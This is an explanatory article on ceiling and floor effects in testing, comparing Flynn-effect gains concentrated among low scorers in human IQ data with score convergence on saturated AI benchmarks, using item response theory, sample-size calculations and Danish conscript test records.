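# Ceiling and floor effects in AI evaluation, and the Flynn-effect pattern of gains at the low end

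## What ceilings, floors and the Flynn effect are

A ceiling effect occurs when a test has too few hard questions to distinguish between strong test-takers, so their scores bunch near the maximum. A floor effect is the same problem at the low end, where nearly every question is too hard for the weakest test-takers and their scores bunch near zero. Both are old problems in psychological testing. They now affect AI evaluation too, because the strongest AI models score close to the maximum on many tests.

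Suppose the average mark at a school rises over ten years. All the pupils may have improved, or only the weakest. If the test has no room to show improvement at the top, the marks will look the same in both cases. A similar question arises with the Flynn effect, the rise in average raw scores on intelligence tests from one generation to the next, since some studies find the gains mostly in the lower half of the population and others do not. It also arises in AI when the best models converge near the top of a test, because either the models have stopped improving or the test can no longer measure their improvement.

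### One test, two classes

An item is one question or task in a test. A raw score is, in the simplest case, the number of items a person answers correctly. For example, a teacher writes ten arithmetic items, ordered from easy to hard, and gives the same sheet to a class of five pupils and, ten years later, to another class of five. In this simplified example, each pupil gets every item right up to some point and every item wrong after it. The first class scores 2, 5, 8, 10 and 10. The later class scores 4, 7, 10, 10 and 10, so the mean rises from 7.0 to 8.2.

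Scores rose by two items at each of the three weakest places in the class. The two strongest places showed no gain, and could not have, because the two strongest pupils in the first class had already answered all ten items correctly. Suppose the teacher also had a longer version of the test, with ten harder items after the same ten.

| | Weakest | Second | Third | Fourth | Strongest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
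| First class, ten items | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 7.0 |
| Later class, ten items | 4 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8.2 |
| First class, twenty items | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 7.8 |
| Later class, twenty items, if everyone improved | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 9.8 |
| Later class, twenty items, if only the weaker three improved | 4 | 7 | 10 | 11 | 13 | 9.0 |

The last two rows describe quite different classes that produce the same ten-item scores. No calculation on those scores can tell the classes apart, so harder items are needed.

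The spread of the scores is misleading in the same way. On the ten-item test, the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores scatter around their mean, falls from 3.1 to 2.4. If everyone improved, the standard deviation on the twenty-item test is 4.0 in both years, and the narrowing on the short test comes entirely from its ceiling, even though it looks like the weak catching up with the strong.

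A floor distorts scores in the opposite direction. If the teacher had used only the ten hardest of the twenty items, the first class would have scored 0, 0, 0, 1 and 3, and a later class in which everyone improved would have scored 0, 0, 0, 3 and 5. Only the strongest pupils would seem to have gained, even though the pupils and their improvement are the same as before.

A test's discrimination is its power to tell apart test-takers who differ in ability. Individual items also have discrimination, which depends on who is taking the test. Every pupil in the first class answers items 1 and 2 correctly, so those items don't help rank that class. Items 12 and 13 would separate its two strongest pupils, but the ten-item sheet doesn't include them.

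Intelligence tests usually report a converted score instead of a raw one. The publisher gives the test to a large sample, ideally representative of the population, and sets the sample's mean to 100 and its standard deviation to 15. This is norming, and the formula is

IQ = 100 + 15 × (raw score − sample mean) / sample standard deviation.

If the publisher norms the ten-item test on the first class, a raw score of 7 becomes an IQ of 100 and full marks become about 115, so even the ablest pupil cannot score higher. One class is far too small a sample for real norms, but the arithmetic is the same. The later class averages about 106 on these norms. If the publisher then norms the test again on the later class, that class's average is set to 100 and the gain disappears from the reported scores. Full marks then give an IQ of about 111.

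A percentile also reports a score against a reference group, as the share of the group that scored lower. If scores follow a bell curve, an IQ of 115 is at about the 84th percentile and an IQ of 130 is at about the 98th. Percentiles preserve rank but not the distance between scores, so they don't show how far ahead the top scorer is.

### The size of the Flynn effect

Publishers reset the average to 100 whenever they revise a test, so ordinary IQ figures don't show the long rise in scores. Researchers see it when they give an old test to new people, or when an institution such as a conscript army keeps raw scores for decades. The effect is named after James Flynn, who published the first systematic comparisons within and between countries in the 1980s. Earlier investigators had noticed rising scores but mostly attributed them to sampling error or statistical artefacts. Flynn at first doubted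 that the higher scores reflected real gains in intelligence, because the increases were too large.

Researchers usually quote the figures from *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015), the first formal meta-analysis of the subject (a meta-analysis pools the results of earlier studies). It covers 271 independent samples with 3,987,892 people in 31 countries, from 1909 to 2013. The average gain was 0.28 IQ points a year, or 2.8 a decade, which comes to about two standard deviations over the whole span. Taken literally, this means a person of average performance in 2013 would score about 130 on the norms of 1909, ahead of some 98% of the people whose scores set those norms. It is better to treat the total as a rough magnitude, because it adds up many shorter comparisons and nobody gave the same test at both ends of the century. Even so, after a rise of that size, a test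 with plenty of hard items for the population of 1909 would have very few for the population of 2013.

The gains differed by type of test and by period. Scores on fluid tests, which require reasoning and almost no prior knowledge (what number comes next in 2, 4, 6, 8?), rose by 4.1 points a decade. Scores on crystallized tests, which draw on knowledge such as vocabulary or the names of capital cities, rose by 2.1. For full-scale IQ, which combines several kinds of subtest, Pietschnig and Voracek estimate gains of 0.8 points a decade in the early years of the 20th century, 7.2 from the 1920s to 1935, 2.1 from then until 1947, 3.0 until 1976 and 2.3 afterwards. Crystallized gains had almost stopped by the last period in the data, 1987 to 2011, at 0.4 points a decade.

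The word "ceiling" can mean two different things in discussions of the slowdown. Among other possible reasons, Pietschnig and Voracek suggest that the benefits of better nutrition may have reached a ceiling in developed countries, and that test-takers can gain only so many points by guessing more freely on multiple-choice items. These are limits on the causes of the gains, and when people reach them, their scores stop rising even if the test could record higher ones. A ceiling effect is a limit of the test itself, so people may keep improving without their scores showing it. The two can look alike on a graph of average scores.

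A mean gain also doesn't show who gained. Most explanations of the Flynn effect assume that the whole distribution of ability moved up, but Pietschnig and Voracek point out that a shift in one part of the distribution would also move the mean. They did not test for changes in spread, but one of their comparisons offers indirect evidence. Eighty-three of the samples consisted of patients, such as people with learning disabilities or psychiatric disorders, who would be expected to score near the bottom. These samples gained almost as much as the healthy ones, but they should have gained more if the gains had been concentrated at the low end. However, patients don't represent the lower half of a population well, and the comparison is too crude to settle the question.

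*Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, a more recent meta-analysis from the University of Vienna, shows that the trend varies by ability. It extends the period covered to 2025 and divides more than 3,000 score changes among over 30 abilities, with yearly changes ranging from a loss of 0.11 points to a gain of 0.30. The researchers warn that the trends support only limited conclusions because the tests often lack measurement invariance, the condition that people of equal ability in two generations have the same expected score on every part of a test. Without it, a rise in scores may partly reflect a change in how people handle the items, for example because certain words have become more common.

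### Benchmarks and frontier models

In AI, the counterpart of the class test is the benchmark, a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, used to compare models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives much the same definition and adds that the tasks are often meant to represent real-world use. One well-known example is GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions at doctoral level. Human experts in the relevant fields average about 70% on it, according to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026). In an automated run, software gives the model each item, checks the answer against a key and reports the share of correct answers.

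Developers test their own AI models, other companies test models they are thinking of deploying, and outside evaluators test models from all the developers. Governments take part too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a Center for AI Standards and Innovation that works with leading American AI organisations to evaluate their models. The center's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes benchmarks as a common instrument that is useful when time or expertise is short but cannot meet every goal of evaluation. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has also begun a programme of its own tests, using data that the models have not had a chance to see in advance.

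A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. A frontier model this year will probably not be one next year, even though the model itself has not changed.

The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) finds that averaging scores over items gives benchmarks a partly superficial resemblance to psychological tests. Psychological test developers fit statistical models to the responses to estimate the ability behind the scores and to find items that do not work. Benchmark developers mostly want to rank models on a task, and whether the items measure some underlying ability is not their main concern. Benchmark scores also lack norms, which let an IQ of 115 show where a person stands in a population. A benchmark score of 88% describes a model's performance only on those particular items, and a different selection would have given a different number.

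Giving models an IQ test would not be enough to fix this. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that a psychological test is calibrated for a defined human population, from the choice of items to the interpretation of scores. The link between score and trait is based on how people respond, so anyone who wants to treat a model's score as a measure of the same trait would first have to establish that link for models.

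### People, models and items

The Flynn effect concerns a distribution of people. Researchers test a population, or a representative sample of it, at two dates. The individuals differ, but the rule for who is included stays the same, so "the lower half" refers to a definite group at each date. It therefore makes sense to ask whether the lower half gained more than the upper half, even if the answer is hard to get.

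In AI there are two distributions to keep track of, one of models and one of items, and neither corresponds to a human population.

Leaderboards don't include every model. Their compilers decide what to include, a single company may enter several versions of one system, and old models drop out. Most importantly, the set of "top models" is chosen afresh at each date. Suppose the top five models on a benchmark score 80, 82, 84, 86 and 88% one year, and the top five a year later score 93, 94, 94, 95 and 95%. The gap between first and fifth has shrunk from eight points to two. The fifth model in the later year need not be a descendant of the fifth model in the earlier one, and may come from another company, so the smaller gap doesn't show that the weaker models caught up. The gap could have narrowed because developers have converged, because more of them are competing and crowding the top places,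 or because the benchmark has run short of hard items.

The same instability affects more elaborate statistics. Researchers have borrowed methods from psychology to estimate the abilities behind benchmark scores. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, object that these estimates depend strongly on which systems and benchmarks were used, while both are constantly being replaced. Romero and colleagues likewise call a population of models a very volatile reference point. Human norms also go out of date, but slowly, at around three IQ points a decade, whereas norms based on current models could be out of date within a year.

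An average score doesn't show how errors are distributed across items. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) analyses the results of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. It separates benchmark accuracy, the score on the fixed set of items, from generalized accuracy, the score a model would get across the wider universe of similar questions. Two models may differ reliably on the fixed set but not on the wider universe, because the benchmark is only one possible sample of those questions. The paper also compares two tasks on which models averaged roughly the same 83%, one about reading simple tables and one about spotting invalid arguments. On the table task, performance varied more between questions, but models were more consistent when given the same question again. On the argument task, performance varied less between questions and more across repeated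 attempts at the same question. An average of 83% can therefore come from consistent failure on some items or from a modest chance of error on nearly all of them, and the two cases leave room for different kinds of improvement.

"Gains at the low end" can also mean that models are getting more of the easier items right but still failing the hard ones. However, items that people consider easy may not be easy for models. On GPQA Diamond, NIST found that question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for models. Romero and colleagues argue that human and AI errors do correlate, given a good measure of difficulty, and cite experiments on tasks such as addition and anagrams. The two findings are probably compatible, because a writer's label is a guess about a whole question, whereas the difficulty of an addition problem follows fairly directly from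 the length of the numbers.

Anyone who claims that AI progress resembles the Flynn effect therefore has to specify whether they mean that weaker models are catching up with stronger ones, or that models in general are improving on easy items but not on hard ones. Either could be true without the other, and a benchmark with too few hard items would be a poor test of either.

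## Why a test stops telling strong performers apart

In the ten-item arithmetic test, each pupil got every item right up to some point and every item wrong after it, so the ceiling took effect only at full marks. In real tests, strong pupils sometimes miss easy items and weak pupils sometimes solve hard ones, so scores gradually become less informative about strong performers, starting well before anyone reaches full marks.

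Item response theory, a family of models from psychological testing, describes this with the probability of a correct answer, which depends on the test-taker's ability and the item's properties. Ability is latent, meaning that researchers can't observe it directly and have to infer it from right and wrong answers.

### Equal gains that look unequal

The simplest of these models has one formula for every item:

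P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

P is the chance of a correct answer. Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale, and a test-taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The graph of P against ability is an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends.

Suppose every item on a benchmark has difficulty 0, and five models each improve by exactly one unit of ability.

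| Ability | Expected score | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 50.0% to 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 1 to 2 | 73.1% to 88.1% | 15.0 |
| 2 to 3 | 88.1% to 95.3% | 7.2 |
| 3 to 4 | 95.3% to 98.2% | 2.9 |
| 4 to 5 | 98.2% to 99.3% | 1.1 |

The weakest model's score rises about 20 times as much as the strongest model's, although all five improved equally. If the rows were five groups of people tested a generation apart, almost all the gains would seem to be at the low end.

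The table also describes two models that start at 0 and 1 and each improve by one unit a year. The gap between their scores shrinks from 23.1 points to 15.0, then to 7.2, 2.9 and 1.1. On a leaderboard the weaker model seems to be catching up, although the two are still one unit apart.

### How many items it takes

How well an item separates two test-takers depends on how much its expected result changes with ability, and on how much chance there is in each answer. On the curve above, a small rise in ability changes P at a rate of P(1 − P) per unit. The variance of a single right-or-wrong answer is also P(1 − P). Statisticians define the item's information as the square of the rate divided by the variance, which here comes to

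information = P(1 − P).

In the Rasch model, the information a question gives about a model's ability is highest, at 0.25, when ability equals difficulty. It falls to 0.09 at a 90% chance of success and to about 0.01 at 99%. Near the ceiling, the difference between two models' expected scores shrinks faster than the noise in their answers.

Items also differ in discrimination, which is how steeply the probability of a correct answer, P, rises with ability. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) uses a discrimination parameter, a, to multiply the difference between ability and difficulty. An item's information is then a²P(1 − P), so doubling its discrimination quadruples its peak information. Even a highly discriminating item gives very little information about a model that is almost certain to get it right.

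A test's information is the sum of its items' information, and the standard error of an ability estimate is one divided by the square root of that sum. A hundred items of difficulty 0 (with a = 1) give a standard error of 0.20 at ability 0 and 0.47 at ability 3. If the test instead has 20 items at each of the difficulties 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the standard error is 0.29 at ability 0 and 0.25 at ability 3. The spread-out test is less precise for average performers but much more precise for strong ones. According to *Mathematical Ability and Socio-Economic Background*, a study of twins, human cognitive ability tests, by contrast, measure average performers well but usually contain only a few very difficult items.

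The same arithmetic gives the number of items needed to separate two models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score p on n independent right-or-wrong items as √(p(1 − p)/n). If two models take separate sets of items, the variances of their scores add up. An ability gap of δ produces a score gap of roughly δP(1 − P), and for 95% confidence that gap has to be 1.96 times the standard error of the difference. Solving for n gives

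n = 2 × 1.96² / (δ² × P(1 − P)).

For two models half a unit apart, the results are as follows.

| Scores centred on | Gap between the scores | Items needed at 95% confidence | Items needed to detect the gap 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.4 points | 120 | 250 |
| 90% | 4.5 points | 340 | 700 |
| 95% | 2.4 points | 650 | 1,300 |
| 99% | 0.5 points | 3,100 | 6,300 |

The last column is more realistic. With the smaller sample sizes, the observed gap falls short of the threshold about half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink a gap as to widen it. Miller's sample-size formula includes a term that accounts for this, which roughly doubles the required sample size.

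*Lost in Benchmarks* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists 198 items for GPQA Diamond and 14,042 for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. By the table's less demanding column, GPQA Diamond could separate the two models if they scored around 50% but not around 90%. MMLU has enough items to separate them even at 99%, at least in principle. A ceiling effect is therefore a matter of degree, and a large enough benchmark can partly offset it.

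This works only if the items are independent. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for these clusters tripled the standard error. Offsetting that increase would take about nine times as many items.

Testing both models on the same items makes the difference between their scores less noisy. If the same items are hard for both models, the luck of which items the benchmark contains mostly cancels when an evaluator subtracts one score from the other. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference was typically about p(1 − p) per item, half the figure for separate sets of items. This lowers the numbers in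 the third column of the table to about 60, 170, 320 and 1,550. The reduction depends on items differing in difficulty, so it would be zero on the imaginary benchmark where every item has difficulty 0.

Averaging over repeated answers helps further, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points for an evaluator to tell them apart using separate items. The required difference falls to 8 points if both models answer the same items, and to 2 to 4 points if the evaluator also averages over many answers to each item.

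A leaderboard, however, compares many models at once, and each pair of models is another opportunity for a difference to arise by chance. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) scored six models, which make 15 pairs, on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The paper concludes that a claim about rank needs both the same-item comparison and a correction for the number of pairs.

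*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) turns the information formula into a rule of thumb. It requires 4p(1 − p), where p is a model's score, to average at least 0.3 across models. The formula equals 1 at a score of 50% and 0 at 0% or 100%. If all the models had the same score, the benchmark would fail this rule when that score exceeded about 92%.

### What happens to a model in training

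Hofmann and colleagues describe a case where a model's score stopped rising although the model probably kept improving. They used the results of 102 language models to estimate how difficult the items on six benchmarks were and how well they separated stronger models from weaker ones. They then tested other models at many points during training, choosing the most informative items for each model's current ability, much as a computerised school test gives harder questions after correct answers.

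On HellaSwag, a benchmark of commonsense sentence completion, the small open model OLMo2-7B showed no consistent rise in percentage correct on 500 randomly chosen items during the last 30% of its training. The ability estimate from 500 selected items, however, kept climbing. A developer looking only at the percentage might have concluded that the extra training was wasted. Over the entire run, the rank correlation between training time and measured performance was 0.91 with the random items and 0.99 with the selected ones.

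The method can't rank the difficulty of items that none of the original 102 models solved, so it assigns them all the same maximum difficulty. If a much better model solves half of them, the estimates can't show which half was harder. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend refitting the difficulties regularly with results from newer models.

Evidence on selecting items is also mixed. *Lost in Benchmarks* ranked a handful of strong models on all items and found that the ranking agreed poorly with one based on human preferences, with a rank correlation of 0.24 (1 would mean identical order). On the 1,000 most informative items, the correlation was 0.90. The 1,000 most discriminating items separated weak models from strong ones but gave all the strong models the same score. But *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026), which builds on the same method, found that 50 items chosen for their information ranked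 models no better than 50 random ones (0.78 against 0.79), and that much of the apparent loss of information at the extremes came from treating uncertain difficulty estimates as exact. The loss is real in principle, but its size on a particular benchmark is less certain than the formula suggests.

Even the spread of difficulty on HellaSwag is uncertain. Hofmann and colleagues found some items suited to models early in training and others to models near the end. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a narrow spread on the same benchmark, and a response pattern with almost no gradient from easy to hard. The two works used different models and fitting methods, and their scales are not directly comparable.

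### Guessing and wrong answer keys

On the simple curve, a hopeless test-taker scores 0% and a perfect one 100%. A model that knows nothing will still get about a quarter of four-option items right by guessing. If the answer key is wrong, a model that knows everything will lose the mark. The four-parameter curve allows for both:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty))).

Here c is the lower limit, d is the upper limit and a is discrimination, as before. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) sets the lower limit to one divided by the number of options, or to zero when the model writes its own answer. In human testing, the upper limit often accounts for careless mistakes. *The Impact of Non-attempted and Dually-Attempted Items on Person Abilities* explains that without this parameter, a few early slips on easy items can make an able person look much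 weaker.

The information formula becomes

information = a²(P − c)²(d − P)² / ((d − c)²P(1 − P)).

The first bracket approaches zero as ability falls and P approaches c, and the second approaches zero as ability rises and P approaches d. On the simple curve, the noise at each end also approaches zero, so less information is lost than if the noise stayed constant. With guessing or wrong answer keys, some noise remains. The next table gives the information in one item with a = 1 for test-takers three units below its difficulty, level with it and three units above.

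| | Three units below | Level | Three units above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guessing, no errors | 0.045 | 0.250 | 0.045 |
| One-in-four guessing (c = 0.25) | 0.006 | 0.150 | 0.033 |
| Upper limit of 95% (d = 0.95) | 0.043 | 0.226 | 0.021 |

Guessing removes seven-eighths of the information about the weak test-taker and a quarter of the information about the strong one. An upper limit of 95% halves the information about the strong test-taker and hardly affects the weak one. Such a limit roughly describes a benchmark where one answer in twenty is marked against a wrong key and nobody knows which, though audits are needed to find the error rates of real benchmarks. Comparing models on the same items reduces the problem, because two models that both give the true answer lose the same marks where the key is wrong. Weak models can also cluster at zero without any guessing, for example on long tasks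 where one failed step makes the final result wrong.

Marking errors have the same effect in tests for people. *Joint Item Response Models for Manual and Automatic Scores* examined open-ended items marked by software. On one item where the software worked very well, it accepted 2.3% of incorrect answers and rejected 0.5% of correct ones. The probability of an answer being marked correct therefore had a lower limit of 0.023 and an upper limit of 0.995, and even these small errors noticeably reduced the item's information.

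*Lost in Benchmarks* fitted the four-parameter curve to 12 language models on 11 benchmarks totaling 41,871 items. Item difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0, while strong models of the time, such as DeepSeek-V3, had estimated abilities well above 3.0. With a discrimination of 1 and no lower or upper limits on the curve, a model two units above the hardest items would get 88% of them right. The paper also found low upper limits on many items in GPQA Diamond and in TheoremQA (a set of university-level science and mathematics problems), and attributed them mostly to vague or underspecified questions.

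Both results need some caution because each item's four properties were estimated from only 12 answers, one per model. If the strong models fail an item, it could be very difficult or flawed, and 12 answers are often too few to tell which. Some items recorded as flawed may just have been hard. If so, strong models had more room to improve on the benchmarks than the difficulty figures suggest.

### Where the gains fall depends on the scale

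The gains in the table are equal only if a unit of ability means as much at 4 as at 0. The answers don't establish this, because a researcher could stretch the top of the ability scale by any rule that preserves order, change the formula for the curve to match, and predict exactly the same answers.

Which of the five models in that table improved most depends on how the gain is measured. The weakest gained the most percentage points, all five gained the same amount of ability, and the strongest removed the largest share of its errors. Moving from ability 0 to 1 eliminates 46% of a model's errors, while moving from 4 to 5 eliminates 63%. All three measures are accurate, but the share of errors removed may be the most useful for someone who has to check every mistake by hand. Converting raw scores to IQs doesn't change which model appears to gain most, because the formula only shifts the scores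 and multiplies them by a constant.

Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, showed this problem in real data. In two large American surveys, the gap in reading scores between Black and white children appeared to grow during the first years of school. They rescaled the scores in plausible ways that kept every child in the same order. This reversed the growth of the gap in one survey and made it much smaller in the other. They conclude that all the growth up to the end of first grade probably reflected scaling decisions. To check such findings, Penney (2017) proposed a way of normalising scores that gives the same result after any order-preserving change.

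Rescaling scores while preserving their order can change whether the top appears to have improved less than the bottom, but not whether it improved at all. A good enough test could therefore refute the claim that the strongest models have stopped improving, but the claim that weaker models are improving faster means little until someone specifies the unit.

### Telling a ceiling from real gains at the low end

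Studies of schoolchildren often run into this ambiguity. *A Causal Framework for Estimating Heterogeneous Effects of On-Demand Tutoring* (2026) found that tutoring helped weaker pupils more. The benefit was 1.87 percentage points larger for each standard deviation decrease in a pupil's predicted mastery. According to the paper, this fits both a ceiling effect and the idea that tutoring does most for pupils who are struggling. In *Actionable Insights from Observational Data* (2026), a study of advanced English classes, the benefit was largest for pupils near or slightly above average and levelled off or dipped at the very top. The test's upper limit might explain the flattening, but it can't explain why the weakest pupils gained little.

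More data of the same kind won't resolve such cases. In *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification*, Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022) simulated data in which the effect of one factor never depended on the level of another. They cut off the scores at one end, or stretched the scale, and ran an ordinary linear analysis. The results often falsely showed that the effect did depend on the other factor, and larger samples produced more of these false findings because they made the distortion statistically clearer. A model designed for cut-off scores fixed the problem caused by the cut-off, but stretching has no such remedy because researchers rarely know how far a scale has been stretched.

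Three checks do help, and they work best together.

A ceiling bunches the top scores together and leaves the lower tail long, whereas a real improvement confined to the lower half shortens that tail. For example, if scores would follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, but the test cannot record anything above 120, any higher score is recorded as 120.

| | 5th percentile | 25th | Median | 75th | 95th |
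|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 75 | 90 | 100 | 110 | 120 |
| After, if everyone gains 15 | 90 | 105 | 115 | 120 | 120 |
| After, if only the lower half gains | 90 | 95 | 100 | 110 | 120 |

In both cases, the 5th percentile rises by 15 points, the 95th stays at 120, and the spread narrows. But if everyone gained, the 5th percentile is still 25 points below the median, and the gap between the median and the 95th percentile has shrunk from 20 points to 5. If only the lower half gained, the 5th percentile is 10 points below the median, and the gap above the median is unchanged.

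Domingue and colleagues note that a histogram is often enough to reveal a hard cut-off, but that many studies don't include a histogram. A gradual ceiling, like the item curve's, is harder to spot. Scores may also have been lopsided from the start, so the comparison needs scores from both dates. The check is even weaker for AI, because a leaderboard has no natural lower half.

Adding harder items to a test can reveal gains hidden by a ceiling, as in the twenty-item arithmetic test. The harder test must measure the same ability, and both the earlier and later groups must take it. It also must not be so hard that a floor hides the gains instead.

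In AI, the harder items can come from the old benchmark. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* takes the three most capable models from the preceding half-year, calls an item saturated if all three answer it correctly, and measures newer models on the rest. But the items that strong models fail include those with wrong answer keys. If 5% of the keys are wrong and a strong model fails 10% of all items, up to half of its failures may be due to errors in the benchmark. Someone has to check the remaining items before treating them as a harder test.

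**Item-level modelling.** *Disentangling Person-Dependent and Item-Dependent Causal Effects* (Gilbert, Miratrix and colleagues, 2025) shows that total scores can mislead even without a ceiling. A teaching programme might help weaker pupils more on items of every kind. Or it might help all pupils equally, but mainly on easy items, in which case strong pupils' totals would barely rise because they already get most of those items right. Both effects can produce identical patterns in the total scores.

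Answers to individual items can show whether a programme raised weak pupils' ability or made easy items easier for everyone. Suppose a weak pupil has ability 0 and a strong one has ability 2, and the programme makes items of difficulty 0 one unit easier for both but doesn't change items of difficulty 2. On the easy items, the weak pupil rises from 50% to 73% correct and the strong one from 88% to 95%. Neither improves on the hard items. If the programme had instead raised the weak pupil's ability by one unit, that pupil would also have risen from 12% to 27% on the hard items. In a randomised trial of a reading programme for second-graders, Gilbert and colleagues found that the apparent advantage for weaker readers came from larger effects on easier items.

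Gains that differ between items in this way violate measurement invariance, which the Vienna researchers found lacking in many studies of the Flynn effect. The same problem can also arise in drug trials. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (2024) warns that if a drug affects common symptoms more or less than rare ones, a trial can wrongly suggest that its benefit depends on how ill the patients were at the start. Detecting this requires the answers to individual items as well as the totals. Many AI benchmarks already publish results for each question, and Wang points out that this lets outsiders do the analysis.

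## Population studies that repeated the same intelligence test

Since 1957, the Danish draft board has given the same intelligence test to nearly every young man in the country. The test, the Børge Priens Prøve, has 78 items: 19 matrix puzzles, 24 verbal analogies, 17 number sequences and 18 problems with geometric figures. None is multiple-choice, so guessing adds very little to a score. Because the items have stayed the same and nearly all the men are 18 or 19, the results show changes across the whole distribution of scores as well as in the average.

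### Fewer low scores in Denmark

The psychologists Thomas Teasdale of the University of Copenhagen and David Owen of Brooklyn College published an early analysis of the Danish scores in 1989. According to Wikipedia's *Flynn effect* article, they found fewer low scores and more moderately high ones, but no increase in very high ones.

*A long-term rise and recent decline in intelligence test performance* (Teasdale and Owen, 2005) later covered 549,149 men tested between 1959 and 2004. The board converts each raw score to a scale from 1 to 9, with boundaries based on pilot samples from the early 1950s. In the table below, skewness is zero for a symmetrical distribution and negative when the lower tail is longer.

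| Year tested | Mean | Standard deviation | Skewness | Men scoring 1 or 2 | Men scoring 8 or 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 4.67 | 2.02 | 0.05 | 15.6% | 8.4% |
| 1969 | 5.09 | 1.90 | −0.15 | 9.9% | 9.4% |
| 1979 | 5.53 | 1.77 | −0.39 | 6.1% | 11.7% |
| 1989 | 5.76 | 1.63 | −0.45 | 3.6% | 12.3% |
| 1998 | 5.94 | 1.58 | −0.49 | 2.8% | 14.4% |
| 2004 | 5.77 | 1.59 | −0.47 | 3.3% | 11.7% |

Between 1959 and 1998, the share of very low scores fell from 15.6% to 2.8%, while the share of high scores rose from 8.4% to 14.4%. An equal gain for everyone, large enough to cut the low scores that much, would have raised the share of high scores to about 32%. This estimate assumes that ability followed a bell curve in 1959 and that a unit of gain means the same at the top as at the bottom.

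Hegelund, Teasdale and colleagues (2021), in *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, extended the analysis to all 1,556,770 men born from 1940 to 2000 who had appeared before the board. On a scale where men born in 1940 had a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, men born in 1980 had an estimated mean of 108.9 and standard deviation of 12.2. The gain was 3.8 points across the birth years of the 1940s, 2.5 across the 1950s, 1.3 across the 1960s and 0.3 across the 1970s. Low scorers gained most, and the initially symmetrical distribution became left-skewed, with a longer tail of low scores.

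Across birth years from 1940 to 1980, the mean and variance of the scores had a correlation of −0.98. This confirms that scores drew closer together as they rose, but it is weak evidence about the cause, because any two quantities that change steadily over the same period will correlate strongly. The mean score, for example, also had a correlation of 0.97 with average height and 0.99 with average years of education.

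The figures for 1980 are estimates. Hegelund and colleagues had total scores for every tested man only in the 1940–1958 and 1987–2000 birth years. For the birth years between, one database had reduced the scores to five broad categories and another left out men the board had judged unfit, so the researchers filled the gap with smooth curves fitted to the complete years. Smooth curves can miss sudden changes. For men born in the 1990s, the curve shows a steady loss of 1.3 points, but actual scores fell 0.4 points between the 1990 and 1991 birth years, dropped another 1.0 point when the board moved the test onto computers, and then levelled off.

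The 2005 table can be used to check the 1980 estimates, because the men tested in 1998 were mostly born around 1980. On a scale set by the 1959 mean and standard deviation, their average was 109.4 and their standard deviation was 11.7, both close to the values from the fitted curves.

Exemptions are another complication, because men who send in medical evidence of a disqualifying condition never take the test. These men are generally worse off in ways that correlate with intelligence. They made up around 5–9% of men born in 1940–1959, 13% of those born in 1987 and about 20% of the youngest. As exemptions rise, fewer low scores appear in the data even if nobody has improved.

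The rise in exemptions can't explain most of the earlier narrowing. Even if the exempted men were exactly the lowest scorers, a rise from 5% to 13% would reduce the standard deviation of a bell curve from 15 to only about 13.6, but it fell to 12.2. Such a rise would also shorten the lower tail and skew the distribution to the right, whereas the Danish scores became skewed to the left. The standard deviation of 10.0 for men born in 2000 is less trustworthy, because by then the board was exempting about a fifth of them.

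### Room at the top of the Danish test

The left skew is a reason to suspect a ceiling, which would also skew the scores left. Sundet, Barlaug and Torjussen (2004) found that early gains among Norwegian conscripts were mainly among low scorers and were followed by stagnation in the 1990s. According to Teasdale and Owen, the Norwegian researchers noted that the subtests with the largest gains may also have been prone to a ceiling effect, which could have created the skew artificially.

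Teasdale and Owen addressed this problem for Denmark in 1989 with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many artificial scores at random from an assumed distribution. Williams (2011), in *Understanding the Flynn Effect*, a review for the magazine of a high-IQ society, reports that they studied samples of 32,862 and 6,757 men and used the simulation to show that a ceiling had not caused the concentration of gains at the low end. Williams doesn't describe the distribution they assumed or how they represented the ceiling, and the result depends on both. A simulation that cut scores off at the maximum of 78 would probably show little effect, since few men come near it, but a gradual ceiling could compress high scores well below that.

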